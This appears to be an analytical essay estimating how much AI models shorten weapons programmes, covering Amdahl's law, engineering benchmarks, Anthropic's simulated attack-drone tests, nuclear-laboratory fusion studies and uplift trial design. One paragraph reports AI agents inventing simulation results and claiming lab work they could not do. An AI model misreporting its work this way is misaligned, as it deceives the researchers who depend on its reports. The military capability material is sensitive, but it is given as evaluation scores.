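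(designs sent for testing per day × days per test) / number of rigs < 1

Here the left side is 0.6 × 5 / 2, or 1.5. To stop the queue from growing, the engineers would have to reject more than a third of the designs before testing, perhaps by simulating them.

A project can be slow even when it consists mostly of software. The ground control system for the GPS satellites is mostly software, and a senior Air Force official recommended cancelling it after it had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not using feedback from users and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. Faster programming might have shortened the list, but the developers would still have needed users to tell them which problems to include.

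### How much a faster task shortens the whole programme

Once the analyst knows which tasks a model can speed up, a short formula gives the effect on the total. Let *p* be the share of the programme's time spent on those tasks, and let *s* be how many times faster they become. If the programme used to take one unit of time, the other tasks still take 1 − *p* and the faster ones now take *p*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole programme, *S*, is the old time divided by the new:

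S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work done with AI, with agents in place of processors.

An illustrative programme might last 120 months, somewhat shorter than GAO's average, with 40 of those months spent on design and analysis, so *p* is one third. If a model makes that work four times faster, the 40 months become 10 and the whole programme takes 90. A twentyfold speed-up would cut the total to 82 months. Even if the model did all the design and analysis instantly, the other work would still take 80 months.

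The result changes a great deal with the project and the actor. These cases are also illustrative.

| Case | p | s | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme above | 1/3 | 4 | 1.33 | 120 months become 90 |
| Software update to equipment already in production | 0.8 | 4 | 2.5 | 20 months become 8 |
| State with engineers to spare | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 120 months become about 107 |
| Actor with no production line | Any | Any | None | No fielded system |

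The software update benefits so much because nothing has to be manufactured. Writing and checking code takes four fifths of the time, and steps such as final tests and installation take the rest. The state with engineers to spare already has plenty of people on its design work, so the model helps it less, and it completes the programme only 12.5% faster.

In the last case, the formula gives no number. An actor that can neither make the weapon nor get someone else to make it will never finish the remaining tasks, so it will never field the weapon, however quickly it gets the design.

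The size of a state's defence industry affects both *p* and *s*. A state with a lot of equipment already in production has many possible projects like the software update, which raises *p*. It may also have thousands of experienced engineers, which lowers *s*. A mid-ranking state with good factories and too few engineers could therefore well save more time per project than the United States.

In practice, most mistakes are in estimating *p*. If design and analysis took only 20 of the 120 months, the fourfold speed-up would give 105 months. If they took 60, it would give 75. An analyst who is unsure about *p* gains little from measuring *s* precisely. The formula needs design's share of elapsed time on the critical path, not its share of the budget or of hours worked. *p* should also exclude time spent waiting within the design phase. If 15 of the 40 months went on waiting for reviews and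 data, only 25 would be open to a speed-up, and the programme would take 101 months instead of 90.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. In the example, testing, production and approval take 80 months, which is two thirds of the original programme but almost nine tenths of it after the fourfold speed-up. A better model can then save at most another 10 months, while the state would save 20 by cutting the time spent on testing, production and approval by a quarter.

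### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up the tasks as if each one began when the last had finished, but real programmes run many tasks in parallel. If engineers design a weapon for 40 months while builders spend 50 months on its test site, a faster design does not make the programme finish sooner. Managers can also overlap tasks that would normally follow one another. The Air Force, for example, planned to decide on initial production of the T-7A in April 2026, two years before most development testing was due to end. GAO warns that heavy overlap often leads to extra costs and delays, because testers may find faults in aircraft that the factory has already built. A model could help engineers correct the design sooner, but mechanics would still have to modify those aircraft.

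A model may also help engineers produce a better design without producing it any faster. If a new missile has a longer range but takes just as long to develop, *S* is 1 and the formula shows no gain, even though the missile is more useful to the armed forces. A better design can also save time. Suppose a programme normally goes through three year-long rounds of testing and repair. If more careful analysis finds enough faults beforehand to make one round unnecessary, the programme finishes a year earlier, and the saving comes from the part of the programme that the formula treats as fixed.

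Engineers can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the design, for instance by replacing a scarce material or choosing a component that a factory already makes. The F-15EX fighter began with mature technologies and went into full-rate production within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track process between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies, and GAO blames this for much of their later delay. The F-15EX was easier to develop than most of these programmes because it is a new version of an old aircraft. But a model that searched widely for proven components might help other programmes start with mature technologies too.

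Replacing a part can itself cause delays. The makers of a US guided bomb dealt with obsolete parts and shortages partly by finding new sources, and officials now regard the new electronics as a high risk to the production schedule. They expect to finish testing the bomb with these components by November 2027. If engineers replace a part to save six months but then need eight months to test the replacement, they lose two months.

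A model could save more time by helping engineers work out which tests they don't need to repeat. In Wang's invented example, a chip project takes 100 units of time, with 20 for design, 10 for coordination and 70 for checking. If design becomes 20 times faster and nothing else changes, the project still takes 81 units. If engineers can also show that three quarters of their earlier checks remain valid after a change, and the record-keeping takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5. Wang stresses that some changes will require engineers to repeat all the checks. This seems particularly likely for weapons whose parts affect one another's weight, heat or vibration.

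Finally, a state may use the time it saves to start more projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this with Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which holds that people with more computing power tend to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. In the example, a team that can complete a design in 10 months instead of 40 can design four weapons in the time one used to take.

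How soon the four designs become weapons depends on the industry behind the team, because each still needs 80 months of other work. A state that can do this work for all four at once finishes them after 90, 100, 110 and 120 months, so it has four new weapons by the time it would previously have had one. Another state that can take only one design at a time through testing and production also finishes the first after 90 months, but it finishes the second after 170 and the fourth after 330.

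| | First weapon | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for four projects at once | Month 90 | Month 100 | Month 110 | Month 120 |
| Room for one project at a time | Month 90 | Month 170 | Month 250 | Month 330 |

This supports the claim about large defence industries better than any speed-up on a single project does. Both states gain the same 30 months on their first weapon, and the difference between them comes entirely from the number of projects they can carry forward. But the argument holds only if the large state has spare capacity. The United States already has 75 programmes in GAO's largest category alone, and some of them share facilities. The production line that delayed the Army's hypersonic missile also makes missiles for the Navy, and its problems helped delay the fitting of those missiles to a destroyer.

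## Testing models on engineering problems

Amdahl's law requires a value for *s*, the number of times faster that engineers finish a task with a model's help. Capability evaluations don't measure this speed-up, but they can show whether it is plausible, since a model whose designs fail will not save anyone much time. They also show how far open-weight models trail the best ones, which matters to any state that can't get access to the best.

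### What a sound test needs

Engineers have to decide which conditions a design must survive, what to test and when to stop improving it. A realistic test leaves those decisions to the model, unlike an exam question, which usually supplies all the necessary information and has one right answer. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) takes this approach in 26 civilian tasks from engineering and computing, such as improving a procedure for sizing the structure of concrete buildings and designing an electric aircraft. The model has between 4 and 18 hours per task. The task writers had a postgraduate degree in the field, ten years' experience or both.

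Scoring should rest on measurements. In the building task, a design gets credit for being cheap only after it passes the structural checks. Cole and colleagues then place each result on a scale that runs from the starting design to an estimate of the best that current technology allows:

score = (result − starting point) / (estimated best − starting point)

If the starting design cost $10 million and the estimated best $8 million, a safe design for $9 million would score 50%.

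A test also needs cases that the model has not seen, because a design tuned to the practice cases may fail on others. Cole and colleagues gave the models some cases to practise on, hid the rest and scored both in the same way. On average, the models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The researchers also asked the models to predict their hidden scores, and the predictions were 21 points too high on average. An actor with a good test range would discover a shortfall like this before production, while others would have little to go on except the practice cases and the model's overly high prediction.

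A score of 50% is also hard to interpret without knowing what an engineer would score. The best baseline would come from experienced engineers with the same brief, tools and time. OWE-Bench has no such baseline, and Cole and colleagues warn that their scores are not percentages of human capability. For many design problems, the model should also be compared with ordinary optimisation software, since a weapons laboratory already has it. Even with a good expert baseline, measuring uplift requires comparing engineers with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

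### Isolating what reasoning adds

The claim about large defence industries concerns reasoning models, so a test should show how much of a result comes from the reasoning. The usual method is to run one model at several levels of test-time compute and keep everything else the same. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) uses this method on four benchmarks, changing the reasoning-effort setting but not the tasks, the instructions or the software around the model.

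Reasoning can improve a model's performance considerably. In *OccuBench* (2026), a set of simulated professional tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% with reasoning off and 82.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 70.2% to 73.8%, but its lowest setting was "low" rather than "off", so the two gains aren't comparable.

Raising a model's reasoning effort may add little near the top of the range. CritPt is a benchmark of unpublished research problems in physics. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem, and a computer can check the answers. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 32.9% on its "high" effort setting, 35.7% on the next one up and 35.4% on "max". The news site The Decoder reported that the best model in the first results,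 in late 2025, scored 9.1%. Scores therefore rose far more with about a year of newer models than with the last two increases in effort.

Artificial Analysis ran these problems without tools. When models can run software and test their work, they seem to keep benefiting from extra time over longer runs. Cole and colleagues tested six models at time limits from 1/128 of the full allowance to the full allowance, or from under four minutes to eight hours for a typical task. Every model scored higher with more time. GPT-6 Astra did best at short limits and Claude Fable 5.2 did best at the full limit, so a ministry choosing between them would need to know how long it was willing to let them run.

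Time limits don't isolate the effect of reasoning very well, because an agent with more time also runs more experiments. Effort settings have a milder version of this problem, since they can change how often an agent uses its tools or checks its work. Turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training that taught the model to reason. To measure how that training affects engineering ability, researchers need to test the same model on engineering problems before and after the training, as DeepSeek did with the AIME.

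### Current scores in civilian engineering

Fourteen models attempted each OWE-Bench task eight times. The table gives each model's average score, its score when only the best attempt at each task counts, and the price of one attempt.

| Model | Average | Best of eight | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% | $105 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% | $235 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | $76 |
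| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 57.1% | $52 |
| Kimi K3.1 (open-weight) | 13.6% | 20.6% | $21 |

Kimi K3.1 scores a quarter as high as Claude Fable 5.2, and its best of eight attempts is still less than half of Fable's average. A state that had to rely on Kimi would get much less help on problems this difficult.

For the best-of-eight column, the official grader picked the best attempt using the hidden cases. Agents that picked by their own practice scores kept only about half of the gain, which for Fable would mean roughly 61% instead of 68.3%. The difference is small and comes from a civilian benchmark, but it favours actors with test sites, who are better able to tell which attempt is best.

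The aircraft task comes closest to defence work. The agent has up to eight hours, a catalogue of parts, a limited number of bench tests and a few practice flights. It cannot run the simulator that grades the finished design by flying it in 34 hidden conditions. The fourteen models made 112 attempts, and one reached the estimated best result.

These scores are low partly because Cole and colleagues chose tasks that models found difficult. Around 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark. The researchers rejected a task if a leading agent already got two thirds of the way from the starting point to the estimated best result. Models would probably do better on ordinary engineering work.

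*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower, more physical test, with 26 tasks involving devices that guide or filter light, such as a chip that separates four wavelengths without using too much power or letting one channel heat the next. Experts made sure every task had a working solution. An independent program rebuilt each submission and checked first whether it was valid, meaning it obeyed the manufacturing and operating rules, and then whether it came within 5% of every performance target.

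GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 0.474 on a scale where 0.5 means matching the reference value. It produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of the designs met their targets. No model passed more than five of the 26 tasks. A model can evidently learn the rules of a field well enough to produce a design that looks finished and could be manufactured, but does not perform as required.

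In the other ten tasks, the agent had to reproduce a device from a published paper about it. This is reasonably close to how a state copies foreign technology from open literature. Every submission was valid, but no model reached the published performance on more than three of the ten tasks. Papers often leave out details that the original team knew, which may explain some of the shortfall. Momeni and colleagues ran most models only once per task, tested designs in simulation, and did not cover manufacturing.

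Models also have a lot of room to improve on broader benchmarks. The best model on *EngiWorld* (2026), which has 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software, scored 44.7 out of 100. Agents rarely completed tasks that required them to coordinate several programs. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests whether systems can build working simulation models in ten engineering fields, and the best system scored 42.86. The two benchmarks use different scales, so their scores are not directly comparable.

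### Anthropic's simulated drones

Anthropic applied the same kind of test to weapons software in September 2026. Each model had a written brief and a small simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. After each flight, the model received a record of it and revised its control software for the next. Wind and other conditions varied between launches, but every model faced the same set of variations. The three tasks were flying into a vehicle, dropping a weight on a target and reaching a destination when satellite navigation was unreliable. Scores were based on measurements in the simulation, such as the distance to the target.

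The first task had nine settings, from a parked, brightly coloured car to vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Each model made five attempts at each setting, with twelve launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches. In the second task, a flight succeeded if the median miss was five metres or less.

| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
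|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a parked, bright car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reach a car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Reach a car in a dull colour | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reach a vehicle, all nine settings** | **20%** | **13%** | **10%** | **1.6%** | **0.7%** |
| Drop on a still target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
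| Drop on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

All the models except Kimi K3 are Anthropic's own. In the navigation task, every model but Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a normal satellite signal and usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal was blocked on the final approach, Opus 5 finished about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination. Kimi K3 finished well over 100 metres away whenever there was interference, and no model succeeded at the hardest setting.

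The overall figure of 20% for Opus 5 depends heavily on the mix of settings. Of its about 108 hits, 48 came from the 60 launches at the parked car, so a different share of easy and hard settings could have made it look excellent or almost useless. The effective sample is also smaller than 540 launches, because the twelve launches in each attempt used successive versions of one program, and a poor first idea could spoil all of them. With only five attempts per setting, a difference such as 13% against 10% means little. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on moving vehicles is much less likely to be due to chance.

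Kimi K3 came fairly close to the best models when it had to drop a weight on a still target, but it fell far behind when vehicles moved or the satellite signal failed. The disadvantage for an actor limited to open-weight models therefore depends on how difficult its problem is.

Anthropic thinks the scores are more likely to understate than overstate what developers could achieve with AI models. The models worked without internet access, a library of complete solutions or a person to help study the flight records, all of which a real developer would have. The first task's score averages every launch, including early ones when the software may not have worked yet, so the finished program could be better than the average suggests. The simulated camera was worse than some that real drones carry. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

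The simulated scenery was far simpler than a real landscape, so software that works in the simulation may fail outdoors. Real drones also differ from one another in ways that a simulation may leave out. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces hardware tests for equipment that has to work on a battlefield. At least one simplification made the models' task harder, because vehicles are easier to camouflage in a simulation than outdoors.

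OccuBench gives an idea of how much the simulator can affect a score. The same eight agents averaged 67.9% in one simulated environment and 29.3% in another. Those environments were language models simulating an office system, which is very different from a physics program, but in both cases the score depends partly on the simulator.

The results are thus a floor on what a developer could achieve with these models in the same simulation, but they do not reliably predict hit rates outdoors, which could be higher or lower. An actor would have to fly real drones to find out, and far more actors can afford that than can afford to test a missile.

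Anthropic's tests also had no expert baseline, because no human engineers attempted the tasks. Every model ran at a high reasoning setting, so the results cannot show what reasoning contributed. The claim about reasoning models and industry would need both comparisons. Anthropic says that it did not measure uplift directly. As evidence that real actors benefit, it cites cases of misuse that its threat intelligence team found.

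### What the American weapons laboratories have measured

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons. They have experts, supercomputers and test facilities, so if reasoning models help large defence industries most, the gains should appear there early. The laboratories have published several accounts of their work with these models, but only some accounts include measurements.

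In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, for researchers at all three laboratories. By August the models were running on a classified network, according to *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), a release from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories. Los Alamos's own August release identifies the model as o3. The planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats.

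The releases give no measurements of the models' effect on this work, such as time saved, error rates or comparisons with earlier methods. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said he hoped that "what once took years could happen in months". Staff at the national laboratories use OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, which shows that the models are popular but not how much they help. The National Nuclear Security Administration also mentions breakthroughs in materials science and the treatment of disease, but it credits them to the Venado supercomputer, and they date from Venado's first year, before the machine moved to the classified network.

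American weapons scientists can use a leading AI company's reasoning model on a classified system, an arrangement most states could not secure. A state without such a partner could run an open-weight model on its own secure computers, but that model would perform less well.

The laboratories' measurements come mostly from work on laser-compressed fusion capsules, which aren't weapons. The capsules are a convenient test because their physics is difficult and the laboratories have good simulations of it.

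In *URSA*, Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's o1 and o3 to a fusion simulation at Los Alamos and asked them to design a high-yield capsule. The agents found designs close to the best in fewer than ten simulation runs. A standard optimisation method needed 47 runs in its best trial from a small starting sample, and 65 from a larger one. In the 2024 Los Alamos study, o1-preview had fallen short of a similar goal. The most detailed fusion simulations can take a day or more on a large supercomputer. At one day each, 37 fewer runs would save more than a month if they had to be done in sequence.

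This is the laboratories' best quantitative result, and it compares the agents with an expert method. But it comes from three runs of the agents in a fairly simple, one-dimensional simulation. The agents also started with a published paper on how to design such capsules, while the optimiser had none of that knowledge. A human designer who had read the same paper might have needed few runs too. The test included neither such a designer nor a model without reasoning, so one can't say how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from reading the paper.

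Grosskopf and colleagues also describe failures that show why agents should not control the scoring. During development, a fault stopped the agent from running the simulation. In one instance it noted the problem but still reported a successful optimisation, with a plausible graph of invented results. In a separate project on alloys, the agent claimed to have made and tested metal samples, and kept making such claims after the researchers told it that it could not do laboratory work. Both projects used 2025 models. Someone who read only the final summary could easily have missed that the results were invented.

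In October 2025, Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, the study that all three laboratories worked on. They built a group of agents on reasoning models and let it choose capsule designs. The agents tried 20 designs per round and looked at plots of the results before choosing the next 20. By the ninth round, all 20 designs were above the threshold for ignition, the point at which the fuel keeps burning by itself.

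The agents reached ignition only in simulation. Shachar and colleagues state that a more traditional optimisation method would also have succeeded, and they see the agents' advantages as flexibility and explanations that a person can follow. They did not time human designers or try a model without reasoning, so the study does not measure uplift or the value of reasoning. For a real experiment, they would first have to calibrate the simulations against experimental data and work out how far the two disagree. They also suggest, but have not shown, that the system is a first step towards AI control of fusion power plants.

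The study illustrates how much software and computing such an agent needs. To explore designs quickly, the agents used an emulator, a fast neural network that imitates the full physics program. Training one typically takes about 3,000 simulations. At around five minutes each, they would take about 250 hours to run one at a time, or much less on a supercomputer. The laboratories wrote the physics program themselves. Los Alamos has released URSA as open-source software, so agents of this kind are much easier to obtain than a trustworthy simulation for them to use.

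Los Alamos has also tried training a model specially for fusion. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026), an April article in the laboratory's magazine, introduced Prospero, which Los Alamos developed with the chip company NVIDIA using 1.3 million scientific documents. At that stage, the team reported that Prospero had learned about fusion without getting worse at basic science, but the article gave no scores. Its larger claims were about the future, mainly that Prospero might design a new experiment, which scientists would carry out before asking the model to improve on the result.

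In October, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) published the scores in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*. They wrote 250 questions about fusion and related physics and put them to 22 models, three times each. Prospero scored about 40 out of 100, 10.7 points more than the model it was based on. It did better than that model on 169 questions and worse on 53. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model without this special training, scored 69.2. A state that spent a year training its own fusion model could therefore be behind one that bought a better general model, although special training may help more in secret fields that general models know little about.

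Even the good models made serious mistakes. On questions that asked for a number, 58% to 71% of a model's answers contained a critical error, such as a wrong unit or an unsuitable equation. The scoring is less objective than a simulator's because it combined checks on the numbers and algebra with judgements by three language models. The scientists agreed with all 30 of the judgements they reviewed.

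Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on these questions but hit the vehicle in only 0.7% of its launches in Anthropic's first drone task. The two tests involved different sets of models, so its ranks can't be compared. Still, its knowledge of physics did not make it good at writing flight software under test conditions.

Radha and colleagues closely examined one problem that helps explain the errors. The models had to calculate how much a ripple between two fluids would grow by an early and a later time. The usual formula works at first and then stops being valid. None of the four highest-scoring models calculated the later value correctly, though two noticed that the formula no longer held. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, found the right answer after the researchers used their existing knowledge of the physics to rewrite the question so that it mentioned the change.

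Radha and colleagues write that agents able to use past experiments to recommend capsule designs are still a future goal. They note that the large American laser facilities can run only a limited number of experiments, so testing could become the bottleneck here too.

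## Measuring the difference a model makes to engineers

A model can do very well on a test and still save a team hardly any time if the team already has people who can do the work, a simulation code that does it better, or another model that is almost as good. At the American weapons laboratories, for example, a traditional optimiser could also have found fusion capsules like those the agents designed.

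High-scoring models can do poorly on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Such a model still provides uplift if an engineer can correct its draft faster than they could write a new one.

### Uplift in hours

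Suppose a structural analysis takes a team 100 hours unaided, 70 hours with an open-weight model and 60 hours with the best closed model, which its developer sells only as a service. The closed model's uplift over unaided work is 40 hours, and its marginal uplift over the open-weight model is 10 hours. Other teams would save different amounts of time with the same two models.

| Team | Unaided | Open-weight model | Closed model | Uplift of closed model | Marginal uplift |
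|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team above | 100 hours | 70 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Team with its own simulation code | 65 hours | 62 hours | 60 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Team without a specialist | Cannot finish | 200 hours | 120 hours | No figure in hours | 80 hours |

The team with its own code gains little from a model because it was already fast. The team that lacks a specialist could not have done the analysis without a model, and the choice of model matters most for that team.

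Which figure to use depends on the decision. A ministry deciding whether to adopt AI at all should use the 40 hours. If a company refused that ministry its closed model, the ministry would fall back on the open-weight model and lose only the 10-hour difference, so the company should use the 10 hours when deciding whether to refuse.

The effect on a whole programme is smaller still. In the 120-month programme used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, design and analysis took 40 months. If all of that work sped up as much as the structural analysis, it would take 28 months with the open-weight model and 24 with the closed one, shortening the programme to 108 or 104 months. Losing the closed model would therefore add four months to a programme of about nine years. This assumes that neither model improves during the programme, which is certainly wrong.

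### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

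| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 177 |

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, and Amazon Ergo was the best American open-weight model with 323.

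The lag limits how much time closed models can save on a long programme. If two states ran identical programmes, one with the best closed models and the other with only open-weight ones, the second could wait 93 days before starting, have equally good help at every stage, and finish 93 days after the first. If it started at once, it should finish no later than that. Closed models should therefore bring a programme's completion forward by no more than about three months, however long the programme lasts. This is less than the four months in the worked case, where the open-weight model never caught up.

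The argument depends on the lag staying the same and on the second state having computers that can run the model. Its weakest assumption is that two models with equal scores are equally helpful to engineers. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to problems they can see. A new weapons problem is more like a private benchmark, so a limit of ten months may be safer than one of three. Epoch AI's estimate, an average lag of four months since January 2026, is between Raschka's current figure and the private benchmark figure.

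The gap also changes quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Developers had released stronger closed models in the meantime, though part of the change could come from the index, because Artificial Analysis revises its tests.

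The gap between the same models also varies by task. Kimi K3 was far behind in most of Anthropic's drone tests, but when it had to work out where social media users lived, its median error was 26 km, against 20 km for the best closed model. A closed model's marginal uplift could therefore be large for most of the drone work, but it would be close to zero for locating people.

Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A government that persuaded a company to share an unreleased model would have a lead of more than 93 days, but few governments could do that.

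### Choices in designing a trial

To replace invented hours with measured ones, researchers need a trial, and its design largely determines what the result means.

To measure the difference a model makes to engineers, researchers should assign it at random. Engineers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and researchers who simply compared the two groups would attribute that difference to the model. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 96 full-time software engineers at Google, which found that AI significantly shortened the time they spent on a complex task. Engineers who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI. If the engineers had been free to choose, the group using AI might have had more of these heavy coders.

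A trial measures uplift if the comparison group has only its usual software, and marginal uplift if that group has another model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot study of marginal uplift. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

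Both models are closed, but the result is relevant to the open-weight gap because they came out only months apart. METR was publishing results from Opus 4.6 by early March 2026, and Raschka's figures date Fable 5 to around June. If the same ratio held in the worked case, the closed model would cut the 70 hours to 39, and its marginal uplift would be 31 hours instead of 10. That is a lot to infer from a pilot with one software task. Still, the result shows that a lag of a few months can matter a great deal to a team with a deadline next week, even if it matters little over ten years.

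Participants should resemble the engineers whose gains are being estimated. *Echoes of AI*, a 2025 paper on programming assistants, describes an earlier experiment in which people with an assistant finished 42.3% faster on average, and those least skilled in the programming language gained most. If the same pattern held in weapons work, estimates from beginners would be too high for a weapons laboratory. But they could instead be too low, because experts are better at noticing when a model is wrong.

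Time is the easiest outcome to measure, but a team that saves 40 hours and leaves a mistake that takes 50 hours to repair loses 10 hours overall. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial of how maintainable code written with AI is, meaning how easily programmers can change it later. Its researchers believe the trial was the first designed to measure this.

A model also changes which tasks people take on. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose a team used to compare four layouts for a bracket in 100 hours. With a model it could compare the same four in 60 hours, a speed-up of 1.67 on the old task. If it instead compares forty layouts in 100 hours, which would have taken 1,000 hours unaided, the speed-up on the new task is ten. But if the best of the forty is only 2% lighter than the best of the four, the gain in value may be tiny. All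 three measures are correct, and a ministry that wants to advertise its AI programme will probably report the tenfold speed-up.

Researchers also have to choose between measuring a single task and measuring a whole project. A single task gives a value for *s* in Amdahl's law but not for *p*, the share of the programme that the model can speed up. A whole project includes all the waiting and physical work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Projects also involve people with different skills. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) used a field experiment to study how AI affects a team's performance and the way its members combine their expertise, which a trial of people working alone can't measure.

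### How many engineers a trial needs

Engineers differ in speed, so a small trial can easily put the faster ones in one group by chance. Suppose finishing times have a standard deviation of 20 hours, which means that about two thirds of engineers finish within 20 hours of the average. The closed model's marginal uplift of 10 hours is then half a standard deviation. The usual approximation for the number of people in each of two groups is

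n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%: if the two models were equally good, the trial would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that a real difference of this size would show up four times in five. With *d* at 0.5, *n* is 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. All 126 would spend a combined 8,190 hours on the task, more than four years of full-time work for one engineer.

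The full uplift of 40 hours is two standard deviations, so by the same formula about four people per group would be enough to detect it. Measuring marginal uplift therefore takes many more people, although it is the quantity that matters for decisions about access.

A trial needs fewer people if each engineer does one task with the model and a similar one without it, in random order. Each engineer is then compared with themselves, so differences between people mostly cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between an engineer's times on the two tasks, the trial needs 2 × (1 − *r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in total. The last column below assumes *r* = 0.5.

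| Time saved | Standard deviations | Total people, separate groups | Total people, same engineers both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 hours | 0.5 | 126 | 32 |
| 5 hours | 0.25 | About 500 | About 126 |

Giving each engineer many short tasks reduces the number further, as does scoring how far people get instead of whether they finish. The main difficulty is finding tasks that are similar enough to compare but different enough that doing one doesn't teach the engineer how to do another.

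Testing the claim about large defence industries would take a bigger trial, because it concerns a difference between two uplifts. Researchers would need well-equipped and poorly equipped engineers, each with and without the model. To detect that one kind of engineer gains half a standard deviation more than the other, they would need about 126 people in each of the four groups, or about 500 in total. Comparing whole projects instead would take about 500 projects. GAO's review of the most expensive American weapons covers 104 projects, all different from one another.

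States will rarely publish even a small trial, because rivals could learn from it which parts of a programme AI speeds up and by how much. Anthropic, a private company, had a similar concern about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers. A weapons ministry would have stronger reasons for secrecy and would probably not invite METR to do an assessment at all.

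Such trials are also hard to run, because specialists with security clearances are scarce and managers will not want half of them to work without a useful tool. A ministry could instead study its own records. METR has examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's work with a coding agent to see whether they could give an upper bound on the time saved. This method needs no comparison group, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent.

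### Trials with experienced software developers

METR's best-known trial is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

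The slowdown is out of date, since the developers used models from early 2025. METR (2025) already considered it less robust than the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That finding weakens the evidence from Los Alamos in 2024, where many participants thought they had worked at least twice as fast. It also applies to METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

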